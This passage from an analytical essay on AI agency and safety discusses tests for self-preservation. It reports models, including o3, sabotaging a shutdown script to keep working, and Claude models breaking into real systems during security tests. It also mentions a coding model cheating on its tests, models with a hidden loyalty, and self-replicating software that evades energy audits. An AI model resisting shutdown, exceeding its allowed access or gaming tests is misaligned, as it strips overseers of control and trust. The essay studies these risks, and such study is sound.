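The poison test is also hard to interpret. Some models usually refused the poisoned route, which looks like putting survival ahead of the task, but an agent that cared only about the treasure might have refused too. The prompt warned that anyone who stepped on the poison would "die soon", and a dead agent can't collect anything. The three models that always complied got 6.7 squares along the poisoned route on average, about half as far as on the safe one, which suggests that the poison stopped them.

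The dispute over shutdown involves the same ambiguity. In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models, including OpenAI's o3, sabotaged the shutdown script and carried on. Researchers at Google DeepMind objected that the models had two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When these researchers made clear that the shutdown took priority, the models stopped interfering. Palisade later reported that some models still interfered when explicitly told not to.

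An investigator could separate the two motives by varying how shutdown affects the task. In one version, the computer shuts down halfway through and the work stays unfinished. In another, it shuts down at the same point but a second model finishes the work. In a third, it shuts down after the last problem. A model whose only goal is to get the problems solved has a reason to resist only in the first version, while a model with the goal of continuing to run has a reason to resist in all three. A model that resists in none may have neither motive, or may have a stronger motive to follow instructions.

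A model's motive for sabotaging a shutdown script affects the remedy, though it may seem irrelevant to someone who just needs to switch the system off. Clearer instructions could fix a conflict between two orders, but they would do much less about a model that wanted to survive.

### What the incidents of 2026 would have looked like

Claude models broke into real systems during security tests while thinking they were in a simulation. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic described the models as discounting signs that their surroundings were real and recklessly pursuing their assigned tasks. This account explains the break-ins without assuming that the models had a survival instinct.

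Only interactional asymmetry, of the three conditions, would have given any warning beforehand. The models would have failed on individuality for the same reasons they would score near zero for closure. They would have failed on normativity because the task came from the testers and nothing happened to a model that didn't complete it. But they had tools and a network connection, and they could turn one instruction into a long series of actions that changed their surroundings.

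A test for self-preservation would also have detected nothing. A model that attacks a server because its task requires it may do nothing to protect itself, and may stop without resisting when the task is over. Self-maintenance matters for safety when it makes a system hard to stop, but it isn't what makes a system dangerous while it is running.

That suggests measuring asymmetry separately from the other criteria. A developer could record how long an agent works between instructions, how many outside systems it changes, and how often it creates a new route after losing an old one. These measurements would show how far the agent could get toward whatever goal it had, but not what that goal was. They would be worth taking before anyone connects the agent to the internet.

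### Safety rules based on biology

Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, wants to build AI safety on the definition of life. Hossaini thinks the debate about superintelligence focuses on the wrong danger, because intelligence alone doesn't motivate anything, and bacteria and invasive species do enormous damage without it. Hossaini sees a nearer danger in a machine that feeds itself and reproduces, which could arrive well before a superintelligent one.

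Hossaini makes three proposals. Engineering standards would limit machines' ability to seek energy directly from their environment. Auditors would look for unexplained patterns in the energy and information flowing through digital networks, much as astronomers search for signals from other civilisations. Governments would prepare to contain an outbreak with methods from epidemiology. Soto and Sonnenschein, writing in the same journal issue, think machines are unlikely to develop agency of their own, but they also support regulating how people design and use AI.

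These rules are appealing because inspectors can measure energy but not motives. They would catch some real risks. A robot that could fuel itself and build replacements would be very hard to stop, and inspectors could recognize that danger without knowing its goals. Containment plans would also help with self-replicating software. Hintze warns that someone could already evolve a tiny replicator to exploit a security weakness rather than to catch blocks.

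An energy audit probably wouldn't find that replicator, though. In one of Hintze's lineages, selection reduced the computation needed for each copy more than 20,000-fold. If replicators compete for computing power, evolution will tend to make them use less of it, and the successful ones will be the hardest to detect from their electricity use. Large models are easier to detect because they need so much hardware, but they can't yet reproduce by training their own offspring at a reasonable cost.

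The rule about energy has a similar gap. Read broadly, it would cover a robot lawnmower that drives back to its charging dock, but not an OpenLife agent that sold enough books to rent its own server, because the hosting company would be buying the electricity. A rule about money, accounts and access to computers would fit software better.

The larger gap is that these criteria miss goals unrelated to staying alive. The Claude models in the security tests ran on electricity that people supplied, as does a coding model that cheats on its tests. A model with a secret loyalty to a country, like a few of those in AuditBench, needs no more power than an honest one.
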